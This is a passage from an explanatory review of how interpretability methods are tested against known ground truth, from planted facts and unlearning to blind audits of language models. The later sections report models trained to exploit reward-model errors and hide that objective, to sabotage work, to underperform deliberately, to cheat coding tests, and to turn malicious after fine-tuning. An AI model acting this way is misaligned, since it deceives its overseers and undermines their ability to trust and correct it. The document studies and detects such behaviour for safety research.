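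Gupta and colleagues answer that their benchmark works as a "worst-case analysis". They argue that a method that cannot find accurate circuits in such small, simple networks will not give faithful results in the most advanced language models. This argument, like the one for artificial activations, holds only if the built networks are easier for the method in every way that matters.

InterpBench reports very small gradients in its networks, possibly because the researchers trained them until they passed every check. The paper suggests that this may explain why EAP and subnetwork probing did badly. If so, these methods failed partly because of how the networks were built, and might do better on an ordinary model.

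The results do not fully carry over even from one built network to another. On the 16 InterpBench networks, EAP-IG scored higher than EAP in 89% of random pairings. On the built network in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, EAP scored 0.73, between the two versions of EAP-IG, which scored 0.71 and 0.81. On ordinary models, where the measure was faithfulness, EAP matched EAP-IG on GPT-2 but was clearly worse on Qwen-2.5.

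The evidence for EAP-IG is more consistent. It was among the best methods on the 16 networks, one of its versions had the highest AUROC on the benchmark's known circuit, and it was usually among the most faithful on ordinary models. These results are a good reason to try it first, but not to trust a particular circuit it returns. Even an AUROC of 0.81 leaves about a one in five chance that a false edge outranks a true one.

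Gupta and colleagues propose building networks that carry out several circuits at once, which would make them more like language models. Researchers could also add backups and measure how each method's precision and recall change as the number of tasks and backups grows. A method that stayed accurate as the networks became harder would deserve more trust on an ordinary model than one that did well only on the simplest networks.

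## Facts written into chosen weights

Besides building small networks around a whole known algorithm, researchers can train one new piece of information into a few chosen weights of an ordinary language model. The rest of the model remains unexplained, but they know where that information is and can check whether a method finds it.

### Finding a planted sentence

In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) used 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. Their four models had learned only from older text. For each sentence, they took a fresh copy of a model, picked a small share of its MLP neurons at random and trained only the weights that carry those neurons' output until the model could reproduce the sentence almost perfectly.

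They then asked five methods to name the chosen neurons:

- Activations ranks neurons by how strongly they respond to the sentence.
- Zero-Out disables neurons one at a time and measures how much worse the model reproduces the sentence.
- Integrated gradients (IG) estimates each neuron's effect from an average slope, as EAP-IG does for circuits.
- Slimming and Hard Concrete, which come from research on shrinking networks, learn switches for all the neurons together, much as subnetwork probing does.

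In the harder version of the test, 0.1% of the neurons held the sentence and each method could name up to 0.5%. Random guessing would find 0.5% of the right neurons on average. Hard Concrete found more than 80% of the right neurons in three of the four models, and the other methods also did far better than chance. In a model the size of GPT2-XL, which has 307,200 of these neurons, 80% would mean finding about 246 of the 307 chosen neurons with 1,536 guesses, compared with one or two by random guessing.

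Most of those 1,536 guesses would be wrong, because the method has to select five times as many neurons as the sentence occupies. So the score shows that the right neurons rank near the top, but not that a researcher could identify them exactly.

The known answer is also slightly uncertain, since a model might not need every neuron that the researchers trained. Chang and colleagues reduced this problem by training fewer neurons. When they cut the share of neurons trained from 1% to 0.1%, all five methods found a larger proportion of those neurons, even though chance performance fell tenfold.

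### Deleting text that a model already knows

The second test used passages that three of the models had memorized during their original training, such as poems, Bible verses and postal addresses. Nobody knows where a model stores these, so Chang and colleagues disabled the neurons that each method identified and checked which passages the model could still complete. If a method identified the right neurons, disabling them should stop the model from completing the target passage but not the others.

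The table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points, by the largest model, Pythia-6.9B. Chang and colleagues did not report results for Zero-Out, which is slow, on this model.

| Method | Target, 0.1% of neurons disabled | Other passages, 0.1% | Target, 0.5% of neurons disabled | Other passages, 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 29.2 | 3.8 | 57.7 | 14.7 |
| Slimming | 24.1 | 4.2 | 48.7 | 11.3 |
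| IG | 16.9 | 2.3 | 32.3 | 4.9 |
| Activations | 11.5 | 2.5 | 26.8 | 8.1 |
| Random neurons | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Both tests rank the two switch-learning methods first, Zero-Out and IG in the middle, and Activations last. A random order would produce the same three groups one time in 30, so the agreement is reasonable evidence that the tests measure something in common. The agreement is less exact than Chang and colleagues suggest in saying that the tests rank the methods in the same order, because Zero-Out removed more of the target than IG in GPT2-XL but less in Pythia-2.8B.

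The agreement also covers only how much of the target each method removes. IG did the least damage to other passages, but it also removed less of the target, so it is fairer to compare the methods' precision at similar amounts of deletion. In Pythia-6.9B, Hard Concrete removed 29.2 points of the target and 3.8 of the rest using 0.1% of neurons, while IG removed 32.3 and 4.9 using 0.5%. The two are therefore about equally precise in that model, although IG does better in Pythia-2.8B.

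Much of the unwanted damage was to related text. Disabling the neurons for one address often harmed other addresses, and something similar happened among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. Hard Concrete may have named the wrong neurons, or the model may use the same neurons for several related passages. The deletion test cannot distinguish between these explanations. If the second is right, no method, however accurate its attribution, could remove one address without harming others.

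### Where a fact is and where an edit works

Many researchers have tested an attribution by changing the component it names, and they take it as support if the model's answer changes as intended. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked whether edits work better in the places where a fact seems to be stored.

They located facts with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. In one example, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 after "The Space Needle is in the city of". The researchers add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", and the probability falls to 0.001. They then restore the original activity in a few neighbouring layers and see how much of the probability returns. If it rises to 0.5, the tracing effect is

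$$\frac{0.5 - 0.001}{0.923 - 0.001} = 0.54$$

so those layers carry enough information to restore about half of the original probability.

Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. They then used an editing method called ROME to replace each fact with a false one, trying nine layers. If tracing showed where to edit, edits should have worked best in layers with a large tracing effect. At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

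These percentages exaggerate the contrast, because ROME succeeded more than 96% of the time on average at every layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But the result also held across other editing methods and other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. There, the layer accounted for 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing was most clearly linked to editing success when the researchers edited the model's response to the same kind of noisy input that tracing uses.

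The tracing may still be correct, because causal tracing is used to find where the information is during a calculation, and an edit elsewhere can still change the result. Suppose layer 17 adds 5 points to the score for "Seattle". An edit at layer 6 that adds 12 points to "Rome" will change the answer without touching layer 17. Similarly, a filter in a school's ventilation can clean the air as well as a filter on a factory chimney can, but that does not make the school the source of the pollution.

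Hase and colleagues show that a successful edit does not establish where a fact is stored. Success at the named layer is weak evidence if edits at most other layers also work, so researchers need to try the same edit at other layers. Knowing which layer carries a fact also does not tell an engineer which layer to change.

### When other components take over

Removing a component avoids some of these problems because it adds no new information that could override the old. But a network can compensate for the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes language models in which disabling one attention layer caused another to make up for part of its contribution. The models had not been trained with parts of the network switched off, which would have been an obvious explanation for this compensation.

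*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured self-repair for individual attention heads in Pythia-1B, using a million tokens of text. For each head, the researchers compared its direct contribution to the score of the right token with how much that score fell when they replaced the head's activity with activity from other text. For many heads in later layers, the score fell by less than the head's direct contribution. The repair was incomplete, so the score still fell by a small but noticeable amount.

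A made-up case shows how this can hide a true cause. Head A adds 4 points to the right answer's score, and head B adds nothing. When a researcher disables A, B starts to add 3 points, so the score falls by only 1. The researcher might conclude that A hardly matters, although it supplied all 4 points in normal use. Disabling B alone changes nothing, while disabling both lowers the score by 4. Similarly, if another power plant had burned more coal to replace the electricity lost when the Mohave plant closed, the air would have changed little even if Mohave had been a major source.

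Compensation can occur without a spare copy of the information. *The Hydra Effect* also reports that late MLP layers tend to lower the score of the most likely token. If they lower it less when the score is already reduced, part of the lost score returns.

Redundancy, where two components do the same work all the time, causes a similar error. It may be one reason Zero-Out found planted neurons less well than the methods that learn many switches together. Chang and colleagues found that the effect of disabling neurons one at a time poorly predicted the effect of disabling many at once.

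The opposite error occurs when disabling part of a network disrupts it so widely that almost any behaviour fails. In GPT2-XL, Chang and colleagues disabled about 300 neurons, either spread over 47 layers or all in one layer. Spreading them out usually removed more of a memorized passage, which suggests that the model stores it across many layers. Layer 1 was the exception. Disabling neurons there also removed much of the memorized passage, but it badly damaged the model's recall of other passages too, probably because the first layers do basic processing that all text requires. A researcher who tested only one passage could have wrongly concluded that layer 1 stored it.

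### Known locations in larger models

The newest tests use larger models and more planted information. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) trained the personal details of 1,200 invented people into models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. It divided the people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the available weights. Text about a group changed only that group's weights, while ordinary text, mixed in throughout, changed all the weights.

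The researchers used the models to test unlearning methods, which try to remove particular information from a trained model. Each method had to erase three groups and keep three others. The researchers used AUROC to score how well each method changed the weights of the groups to be erased more than other weights. For each method, they used the measure of change that suited it best. The table shows the results for email addresses in the larger model. The researchers gave one simple method, OracleGrad, the correct locations.

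| Method | AUROC (chance is 0.5) | Share of address tokens still correct | Change on a general knowledge test, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 37.1% | +0.2 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 1.6% | −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.512 | 9.8% | −28.8 |
| OracleGrad | 0.911 | 1.6% | −1.5 |

MemFlex appeared to erase the addresses as completely as OracleGrad, but it changed the wrong weights. After the researchers trained the models on question-and-answer examples about other people, many of the addresses came back in MemFlex's model, while OracleGrad's model leaked the fewest. MemFlex had probably stopped the model from producing the addresses without removing the underlying information.

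SimNPO damaged the model broadly, lowering its score on the general knowledge test by 28.8 points. The damage could pass for precise removal because the model retained few addresses and still answered every question about the people whose information it was supposed to keep. But the model was trained on those questions during the erasure, so they could not reveal harm elsewhere.

The AUROC scores look much worse than the results for planted sentences, but they do not overturn those results, because Boglioni and colleagues tested none of the five methods that Chang and colleagues had used and scattered the information over single weights instead of whole neurons. AlphaEdit always changes layers 4 to 8, so it had little chance of a high score when the target was spread evenly across nearly all layers. Restricting the comparison to the parts that AlphaEdit and MemFlex could edit did not improve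 their scores, so both methods were also imprecise within those parts.

OracleGrad used a different training objective from the other methods, so its results don't show that unlearning works better when it targets the weights that hold the fact. Testing this would require a version of OracleGrad that changes an equal number of wrong weights.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, ran this kind of control on two models with 7 and 8 billion weights. They trained facts about invented authors into a random 10% of the MLP neurons' output weights, then tried to remove the facts by changing either those weights or another random 10%. Across four unlearning methods, changing the correct weights gave no significant advantage in the balance between forgetting the target and keeping everything else (smallest p-value 0.31). In a separate comparison, where the facts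 had not been planted in chosen weights, three existing methods for choosing which weights to change did slightly worse than a random choice.

This strengthens Hase and colleagues' conclusion, because Lee and colleagues knew the true location and did not have to rely on tracing. The location may still affect whether the information can return. Lee and colleagues compared what the models remembered after unlearning, but not how easily further training restored the facts, and the methods in LACUNA differed most on that measure.

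Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025) report similar evidence in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. They looked for the components in Gemma models that retrieve facts about a subject, rather than those that later turn the facts into an answer. Editing only the retrieval components gave a better balance between removing facts and preserving other abilities than editing components chosen by their effect on the output. The changes also held up better against retraining and rephrased questions. So the conclusion that locating a fact does not help to edit it may apply mainly to causal tracing and similar methods, and to whether an edit works at first.

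### Confining a capability during training

Gradient routing controls where a network learns something in the first place. In ordinary training, each piece of text produces a gradient, which tells the training procedure how to change every weight to reduce the error. Gradient routing multiplies parts of the gradient by a mask that depends on the text. In its simplest form, the change to weight i is

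$$\Delta w_i = -\eta \, m_i(x) \, \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial w_i}$$

where L is the error on text x, η is the step size, and the mask m is 1 if this text may change the weight and 0 if not. Suppose ordinary training on a virology article would change three weights by 0.3, −0.2 and 0.5. With the mask (0, 0, 1), only the third weight changes.

In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) added extra neurons to a small model and used masks to direct what it learned from stories about trees and forests towards those neurons. They deleted the neurons after training. They also found that the chosen location picks up related material they had not directed there, an effect they call absorption. In a model with 303 million weights, they directed learning about the single token "California" to one number in the residual stream. Afterwards, tokens such as "Oregon", "Texas"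 and "Sacramento" were also strongly associated with that number.

Absorption is useful because developers cannot label every dangerous document. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and confined biology to certain neurons and attention heads. Labelled biology text could change only those parts, and the researchers switched them off while training on text clearly about other subjects. Text whose subject was uncertain could change all the weights. After the researchers deleted the biology parts, the model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to regain its knowledge, compared with 13 million after a conventional unlearning method. A model never trained on biology or related subjects also needed 92 million.

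Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test so far in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, using models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. They gave an 800-million-weight model separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code. Deleting a module left the model about as poor at that subject as a model trained without the subject's data. The general weights also learned a little from the specialist text, so some of that knowledge could be outside the modules.

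The models trained without the data are especially useful for testing attributions because they show how much other text a perfect deletion should affect. Chang and colleagues could not measure this when they disabled neurons for a poem, because they had no copy of the model that had never learned the poem. With a filtered model, if deleting a module makes the original model worse at chemistry as well as virology, researchers can check whether the model that never trained on virology shows the same loss.

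Deleting a module tests the training method, though, because the researchers already know where the module is. To test an attribution method, they could give it the complete model without marking the modules and see whether it identifies the virology module when the model answers a virology question. The module's neurons would be a more realistic target than the randomly scattered weights in LACUNA, and the model would have learned virology during its original training rather than as a late addition.

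### Does forced information behave like ordinary information?

Boglioni and colleagues found that their models memorized fewer details when each group was confined to 5% of the weights than when training could change all of them. With 1% or 2%, the models learned too little to be useful for the test. In early trials, scattered single weights worked about as well as whole neurons and attention heads. A model can apparently store a fact in many different places, so being able to force it into one of them does not show that ordinary training would have put it there.

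Planted information may also be easier to separate from the rest. Chang and colleagues gave each sentence its own copy of the model, and Boglioni and colleagues gave each group its own weights. In ordinary training, related addresses or poems can share neurons. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) compared models with the same data and unlearning methods. With all three methods, models in which different kinds of knowledge were more separate lost less of what they were supposed to retain. A method that removes a planted fact cleanly could therefore do much more damage when it removes an ordinary one. Anthropic warns that some dangerous capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly.

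Some evidence points the other way. The methods that were best at finding planted sentences were also best at deleting passages that models had learned normally. In the study by Shilov and colleagues, unlabelled text on the subject to be removed mainly changed the weights set aside for that subject, although nothing forced it to. Less of it leaked into the other weights as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. But labelled text had already prepared the set-aside weights for the subject, which does not happen in an ordinary model.

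For a direct comparison, researchers could plant the same facts in two copies of a model, once in chosen weights and once through unrestricted training. Boglioni and colleagues have already trained both versions. Researchers could apply the same unlearning method to each and compare the damage to other knowledge and the speed of relearning. They could also disable components in both versions and measure how much the remaining ones compensate. If the two copies differed widely, success at finding facts planted in chosen weights would be weak evidence that a method can find facts a model learned in the ordinary way.

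## Language models trained to hold a hidden objective, and audited blind

When researchers plant a fact in a model, they know where it is stored. An objective is harder to confine to a few weights, because it can affect answers on almost any subject. Researchers can still train a model to pursue an objective, so that they know the cause of its behaviour but not where in the model that cause is located. In an auditing game, they then ask auditors who do not know the objective to find it.

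### A model that exploits errors in its own training

Marks and colleagues proposed these games in March 2025, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Their model's hidden objective was to exploit errors in a reward model, a second network that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. Developers train chatbots to give answers with high predicted ratings. If the reward model wrongly gives extra points for chocolate in recipes, the chatbot can learn to add chocolate whether or not anybody wants it.

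Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from the public Llama 3.3 70B. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 errors in reward models, such as a preference for answers that recommend a film or use needless decimal places. They then trained it to favour answers that exploited these errors, and finally to keep its objective secret.

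In the second stage, the team chose five of the errors and left out every example that involved any of them. The model still exploited those five more often after this stage than before. Because it had read about them but never practised exploiting them, this is good evidence that it had learned a general tendency rather than a list of habits, although a model that acted out whatever the documents described would pass the same test.

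Four teams of people investigated the original model without knowing its objective, and three of them found it. With so few teams, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 19% to 99%. The same people cannot repeat the audit once they know the objective.

Researchers can repeat the game with AI agents as often as they like. According to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, an agent solved the same game in 13% of runs. In single runs, the agent tended to fixate on an early hypothesis, and pooling the findings of many runs raised the success rate to 42%. Four independent attempts, each with a 13% chance of success, would include at least one success 43% of the time, so much of this gain could come from having more attempts. Anthropic also used this game to develop the agent, which may have inflated both figures.

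### From a feature to an objective

Anthropic found that interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to winning. One feature from the replication shows how the two could work together. Sheshadri and colleagues used an SAE to find the features most active at the start of the model's turn, over a large set of prompts. One of the top 20 was active wherever the model exploited an error, for example by giving a country's population in brackets, recommending a film or urging the user to vote. It was also active where the invented training documents described the errors.

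An auditor might first notice that one feature responds to film tips, decimal places and voting advice, which have little in common. Searching for training documents that activate the feature would turn up descriptions of errors in reward models. The auditor could then suspect that the model's objective was to get high scores from a flawed reward model, and test this by asking questions where other errors described in the documents would apply.

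No auditor has shown that this route works with this feature. Sheshadri and colleagues already knew the objective when they examined the feature, and they say they are unsure whether finding it would have helped an auditing team. The feature's meaning is also not obvious, since it was mostly active on technical text in the original Llama model.

They also observed the feature without changing it. It may help to produce the film tips, or it may only register that a remark is out of place. Checking the model's answers cannot show which. In one of Anthropic's runs, interpretability tools led the agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often. The agent then confirmed the habit, but this check did not show which component caused it.

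### What a win measures

Auditors win by describing the objective correctly, which they can do without naming a component or looking inside the network. Marks and colleagues tried two ways of prompting their model outside an ordinary conversation, which revealed information about the errors in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples. At the higher rate, 20 samples would include at least one revealing answer 91% of the time. Both methods almost always failed on the replication. An auditor with access to the training data could learn the objective by reading the documents. Winning in either of these ways does not test an attribution to a component, just as an analyst who blames a refinery after learning of its accident from the news has not tested the lanthanum marker.

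### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) turned the auditing game into a benchmark of 56 models. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. The team made four versions for each behaviour, teaching it through either example conversations or documents describing it, and then applying either weaker or stronger training against confession.

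An AI agent could chat with each model and, in 12 of the 13 set-ups, use one additional tool. It then submitted ten guesses and succeeded if a judge matched any of them to the hidden behaviour. Each set-up had 16 runs per model, for a total of 896.

| Set-up | Runs won |
|---|---|
| Model continues raw text, with many automatically written prompts | 58.0% |
| Model writes the user's messages, with many automatically written prompts | 53.2% |
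| Agent supplies the start of the answer, with many automatically written prompts | 51.6% |
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Each of the three prompting methods above, with prompts written by the agent | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Changing activations to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only prompting. SAEs and the logit lens gave little benefit on any type of model. The logit lens treats activations in the middle of a network as if they were predictions of the next word.

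The benefit of examining a model's internals also depended on how the team had trained it. On models taught with documents and given the weaker training against confession, the five tools that use internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, they lowered it by between 3 and 4 percentage points. Testing only on the first type of model would have made these tools look more useful than they were.

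With ten guesses, an agent that never spoke to the model could win some games by listing common faults such as flattery. Running such an agent would show how much of the 35.5% for chat comes from investigating the model.

### When the evidence is there and the agent misses it

A tool can find the right evidence without improving the auditing agent's answer. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. One of their models cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes only the given tests. SAE features pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, a strong clue, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating.

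Tools can also mislead agents. When the researchers changed a model's activations to encourage honesty, the model often reported faults it did not have, and the agents spent their time investigating them. In other cases, agents barely used their tool. In two thirds of the runs where agents could have the model continue raw text, they never did.

The clearest success for SAEs involved a model trained to be sceptical of AI regulation. The agent discovered this scepticism in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, and in 8 with SAE features about AI governance and criticism of government. This shows that features can give an agent a useful lead, but the researchers picked the example from hundreds of combinations of model and tool, and SAEs hardly helped on average. The agent also confirmed the lead by questioning the model, so the result does not show that those features cause the scepticism.

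A low score in AuditBench can therefore mean that the tool found nothing or that the agent misused what it found. A tool can also score well because its output led the agent to ask a good question, even if the feature it reported plays no part in the behaviour.

### What a tool adds to a conversation

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues tried to separate what a tool reveals from what an auditor could learn by asking. In *Pando* (2026), they trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule based on one to four of ten listed facts. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others. A third of the models had learned to give their true reasons, a third had no training in giving reasons, and a third confidently gave false ones.

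When the models gave their true reasons, asking them worked at least as well as any internal tool. For the other models, methods that estimate how strongly each fact affects the answer improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. The logit lens, SAEs and circuit tracing did not reliably help. Zhong and colleagues found that most of these readings reflected which facts were in the input, rather than which ones the model used. An SAE can correctly show that a network represents a car's colour even if the colour has no effect on the decision.

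They also prove a limit on how much a tool can improve the best possible predictions:

$$\text{gain in accuracy} \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}$$

Here Y is the model's decision on a new case X, D is the set of known decisions, V is the model's own explanation, and W is the tool's output. The quantity I measures how much W reveals about Y beyond what D, V and X already reveal. If I is 0.02 (in natural units), the gain is at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points. If I is zero, the tool adds no information about Y, however accurately it describes the network. A real agent may still benefit, because the tool could present the same information in a form that is easier to use.

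Predicting new decisions is a stricter test than naming an objective, because a vague description will often predict wrongly. The researchers know which facts each rule uses, so they can check claims about inputs but not claims about components.

### Audits that include innocent models

Every model in AuditBench has a hidden behaviour, and the agent must submit guesses, so the benchmark cannot measure false alarms. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, looked for false confessions in a model without a planted behaviour. They trained it on the answers of another ordinary model, pressed it to name its goal, and had a judge check its replies for each of the 14 AuditBench behaviours. For 12 of them, the judge counted at most 1.5% of replies as confessions. For the other two, self-promotion and seeking an emotional bond with users,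 the rate reached 16.5%, because the model often made up a goal about keeping users engaged or promoting its fictional developer. A blind auditor would not be checking for particular behaviours, as the judge was, and could mistake any invented goal for a real one.

Even a modest rate of false alarms matters when few models have a planted objective. Suppose an auditor reports a hidden behaviour in every model with a planted objective and in 20% of models without one. If half the models have no planted objective, 17% of the auditor's reports will be false alarms, but if 99 in 100 have none, 95% will be. Some of these false alarms may describe real behaviours that the models learned in ordinary training, but they would still be wrong about a planted objective.

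Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, included benign models in a blind audit. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic and added two benign versions. An automated agent tested all five models, and a human auditor had two hours to review the results. The auditor classified all five correctly, which would happen by guessing once in 32 attempts, or once in ten if the auditor knew there were three saboteurs.

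Without the human, the agent's overall reports and scores exposed only one of the three. The agent had recorded clear sabotage by the other two in individual conversations, but it left out this evidence when it summarized thousands of them. The human found it by reading the conversations that scored highest for concerning behaviour.

The automated result depended strongly on the comparison model. All three saboteurs scored clearly worse than the Claude model then available to the public, so the agent could have flagged them all by that standard. But the two benign models also scored worse, so the agent could have flagged them too.

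Treutlein and colleagues did not train their saboteur models to conceal anything, so the result is weak evidence about models that hide their objectives. The AuditBench paper describes an earlier game by Taylor and colleagues (2025) in which auditors who could only question the models failed to identify those that deliberately underperformed.

### Testing the component as well as the objective

To test a component, an auditor would have to predict the effect of changing it before anyone makes the change, just as the Grand Canyon modellers had to predict the tracer levels before seeing the measurements. The auditor might predict that switching off the feature in the replication will reduce the share of answers with unwanted film tips from 60% to below 20%. The auditor should also predict the effect on ordinary factual answers and on the other errors, including the five that the researchers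 left out of the second training stage.

The range of effects matters because a feature that only promotes film tips would pass the first part of the test. If the feature carries the general objective, switching it off should also reduce the needless decimals and the advice about voting. Switching off other features with similar activity would show whether any disturbance of that size has the same effect. A failed prediction would be evidence against the attribution but would not disprove it, because other components can compensate for the missing feature.

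The researchers should then repeat the intervention on a matched model that lacks the objective. Suppose the matched model gives film tips in 6% of answers:

| Film tips | Model with the objective | Matched model | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 60% | 6% | |
| After, outcome A | 20% | 2% | The feature supports film tips in general |
| After, outcome B | 8% | 6% | The feature carries much of what the training added |

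In outcome A, switching off the feature removes two thirds of the film tips in both models. An auditor who tested only the first model could wrongly conclude from this large drop that the feature carried the objective.

The original Llama model is a poor match because it lacks both the objective and everything else the trained model learned from the additional training, such as the style of the documents. A better match would be the same original model trained on equally many documents and conversations about the same subjects, but without the objective. One of the benign models in the sabotage audit comes fairly close, because the researchers trained it further on documents about how Claude should behave. But that audit scored only whether a model was a saboteur.

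*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* comes closer to identifying where in a model a hidden behaviour is located. It compares the weights of AuditBench models with those of a reference model and splits the difference into separate patterns of change, ranked by strength. The paper reports that keeping only the strongest pattern isolates the planted behaviour, which suggests that training concentrated it there.

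Some of that concentration may come from the training method used for AuditBench's models, which limits the change in each block of weights to a small number of patterns, at most 64 for the behaviour itself. Ordinary training has no such limit and could spread an objective more widely. Researchers could check this by training the same behaviour without the limit and repeating the comparison.

### Are planted objectives easier to find?

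Narrow training on one behaviour can leave traces that interpretability tools easily detect. *The Model Organism Lottery*, by Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), tested how much this depends on the training method. They trained 61 small models to have harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that different versions of a quirk appeared about equally often.

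They then used activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracles identified the quirk with an average accuracy of 41.1% across the trained models, but only 10.8% for versions in which the researchers had worked the quirk into the data from the model's original training. That training method is closer to how an unintended behaviour would arise, so the result suggests that the usual tests are too easy. Changing the order of the training data made little difference in the one model family where the researchers tried it, so chance is unlikely to explain the lower accuracy.

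But adding unrelated data, another way to make the training more realistic, had no consistent effect. Across eight comparisons, the oracles' accuracy fell substantially in two, rose substantially in two and barely changed in four. The models were also far smaller than those in AuditBench, so the gap may not be the same size in larger models.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied behaviours that nobody had planted. For example, the model Gemma-3-27B misread a line of code in 26 of 30 answers when two of its inputs were named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in one of 30. An AI agent had to predict whether changes like this would affect a behaviour. It did no better with activation oracles, SAEs or a tool that describes activations in words than with the conversation alone. All three had helped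 in earlier audits of planted behaviours.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted quirk often appears in the activations as a topic unrelated to the conversation. An unplanned behaviour may instead come from an ordinary detail of the prompt, which the agent can already see. The tools' descriptions usually included both the detail and the behaviour, but almost never a causal link between them.

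This is evidence that success on planted behaviours may not carry over, but the two tasks differ. An agent in AuditBench has to discover a behaviour, whereas here it already knew the behaviour and had to judge a proposed cause. The researchers also excluded tools that change a network's internals, because these could reveal the answer directly, so the result provides no evidence about activation patching.

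Planted objectives can also be harder to find than unintended flaws. Researchers often train their models not to confess, while an unintended flaw such as the misread code may be visible in ordinary answers. Narrow training can also damage a model, which may obscure the planted behaviour. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 19 of the small models with harmless quirks. The logit lens revealed more about the quirk in models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76.

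The pattern was less consistent in models that Wang and colleagues trained to make biased medical decisions. Among models with a racial bias, a similar tool revealed the bias more clearly in those that answered medical questions more accurately (a correlation of 0.49). Among models with a gender bias, it revealed the bias less clearly in those that were better at general conversation (−0.40). The models also differed in other ways, so these correlations do not show that preserving a model's abilities makes its biases easier or harder to find.

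## Known training changes in ordinary language models

Auditing games use models built to be audited, but developers also change the training of ordinary models, and they know what they changed and when. If a model's behaviour then shifts, researchers can use the training record as they would the log of a factory shutdown, and look for the components that changed in response.

### Bad advice and the "toxic persona" feature

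Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers on unrelated subjects, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI then looked for the features responsible (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025).

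For one study, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions on each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Models fine-tuned on either kind of wrong answer became broadly misaligned. After training on bad car advice, for example, one model listed robbing a bank first among its ideas for making money quickly. Models fine-tuned on the correct answers did not become broadly misaligned, so the wrong answers caused the change, rather than the subject or the extra training.

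The team then compared the model before and after fine-tuning:

1. They used an SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model.
2. On 44 test prompts, they measured how much each feature's average activity rose, and ranked the features by their average rise across nine misaligned models.
3. They steered the original model with each of the top 1,000, which means adding a multiple of the feature's pattern to the activations.
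4. They tried a range of strengths for the 40 features with the largest effects, and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment while leaving at most 10% of answers incoherent.

The strongest of these features had ranked tenth in step 2. Wang and colleagues named it "toxic persona" because it is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters and on prompts that tell a chatbot to play a character without its usual rules. Raising its activation made the original GPT-4o answer like a comic villain, and lowering it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. According to OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), lowering it almost completely suppressed the effect of training on insecure code, but not the effect of training on bad legal advice.

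Steering shows that the feature can produce malicious answers, but not that the training acted through it. To check this link separately, Wang and colleagues increased the feature's activity in the original model, without retraining it, and measured how well the model predicted the answers in each data set. The prediction error fell on all the sets of wrong advice and rose on almost all the sets of correct advice. Any change that made the feature more active would therefore have helped the model fit the wrong answers.

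The feature accounts for only part of the behaviour. Raising it produced more illegal suggestions but not more factual errors, although raising a sarcasm feature did produce more factual errors. Each set of bad advice produced its own mixture of faults, and no single feature reproduced any of these mixtures.

Wang and colleagues also propose using the feature as an early warning. When they mixed wrong answers with correct ones in the training data, the feature's activity rose substantially at 5% wrong answers. Misalignment appeared by 25% for health advice and by 75% for code. But the models trained on 5% wrong answers gave no misaligned answers in the tests, so the raised activity could also count as a false alarm.

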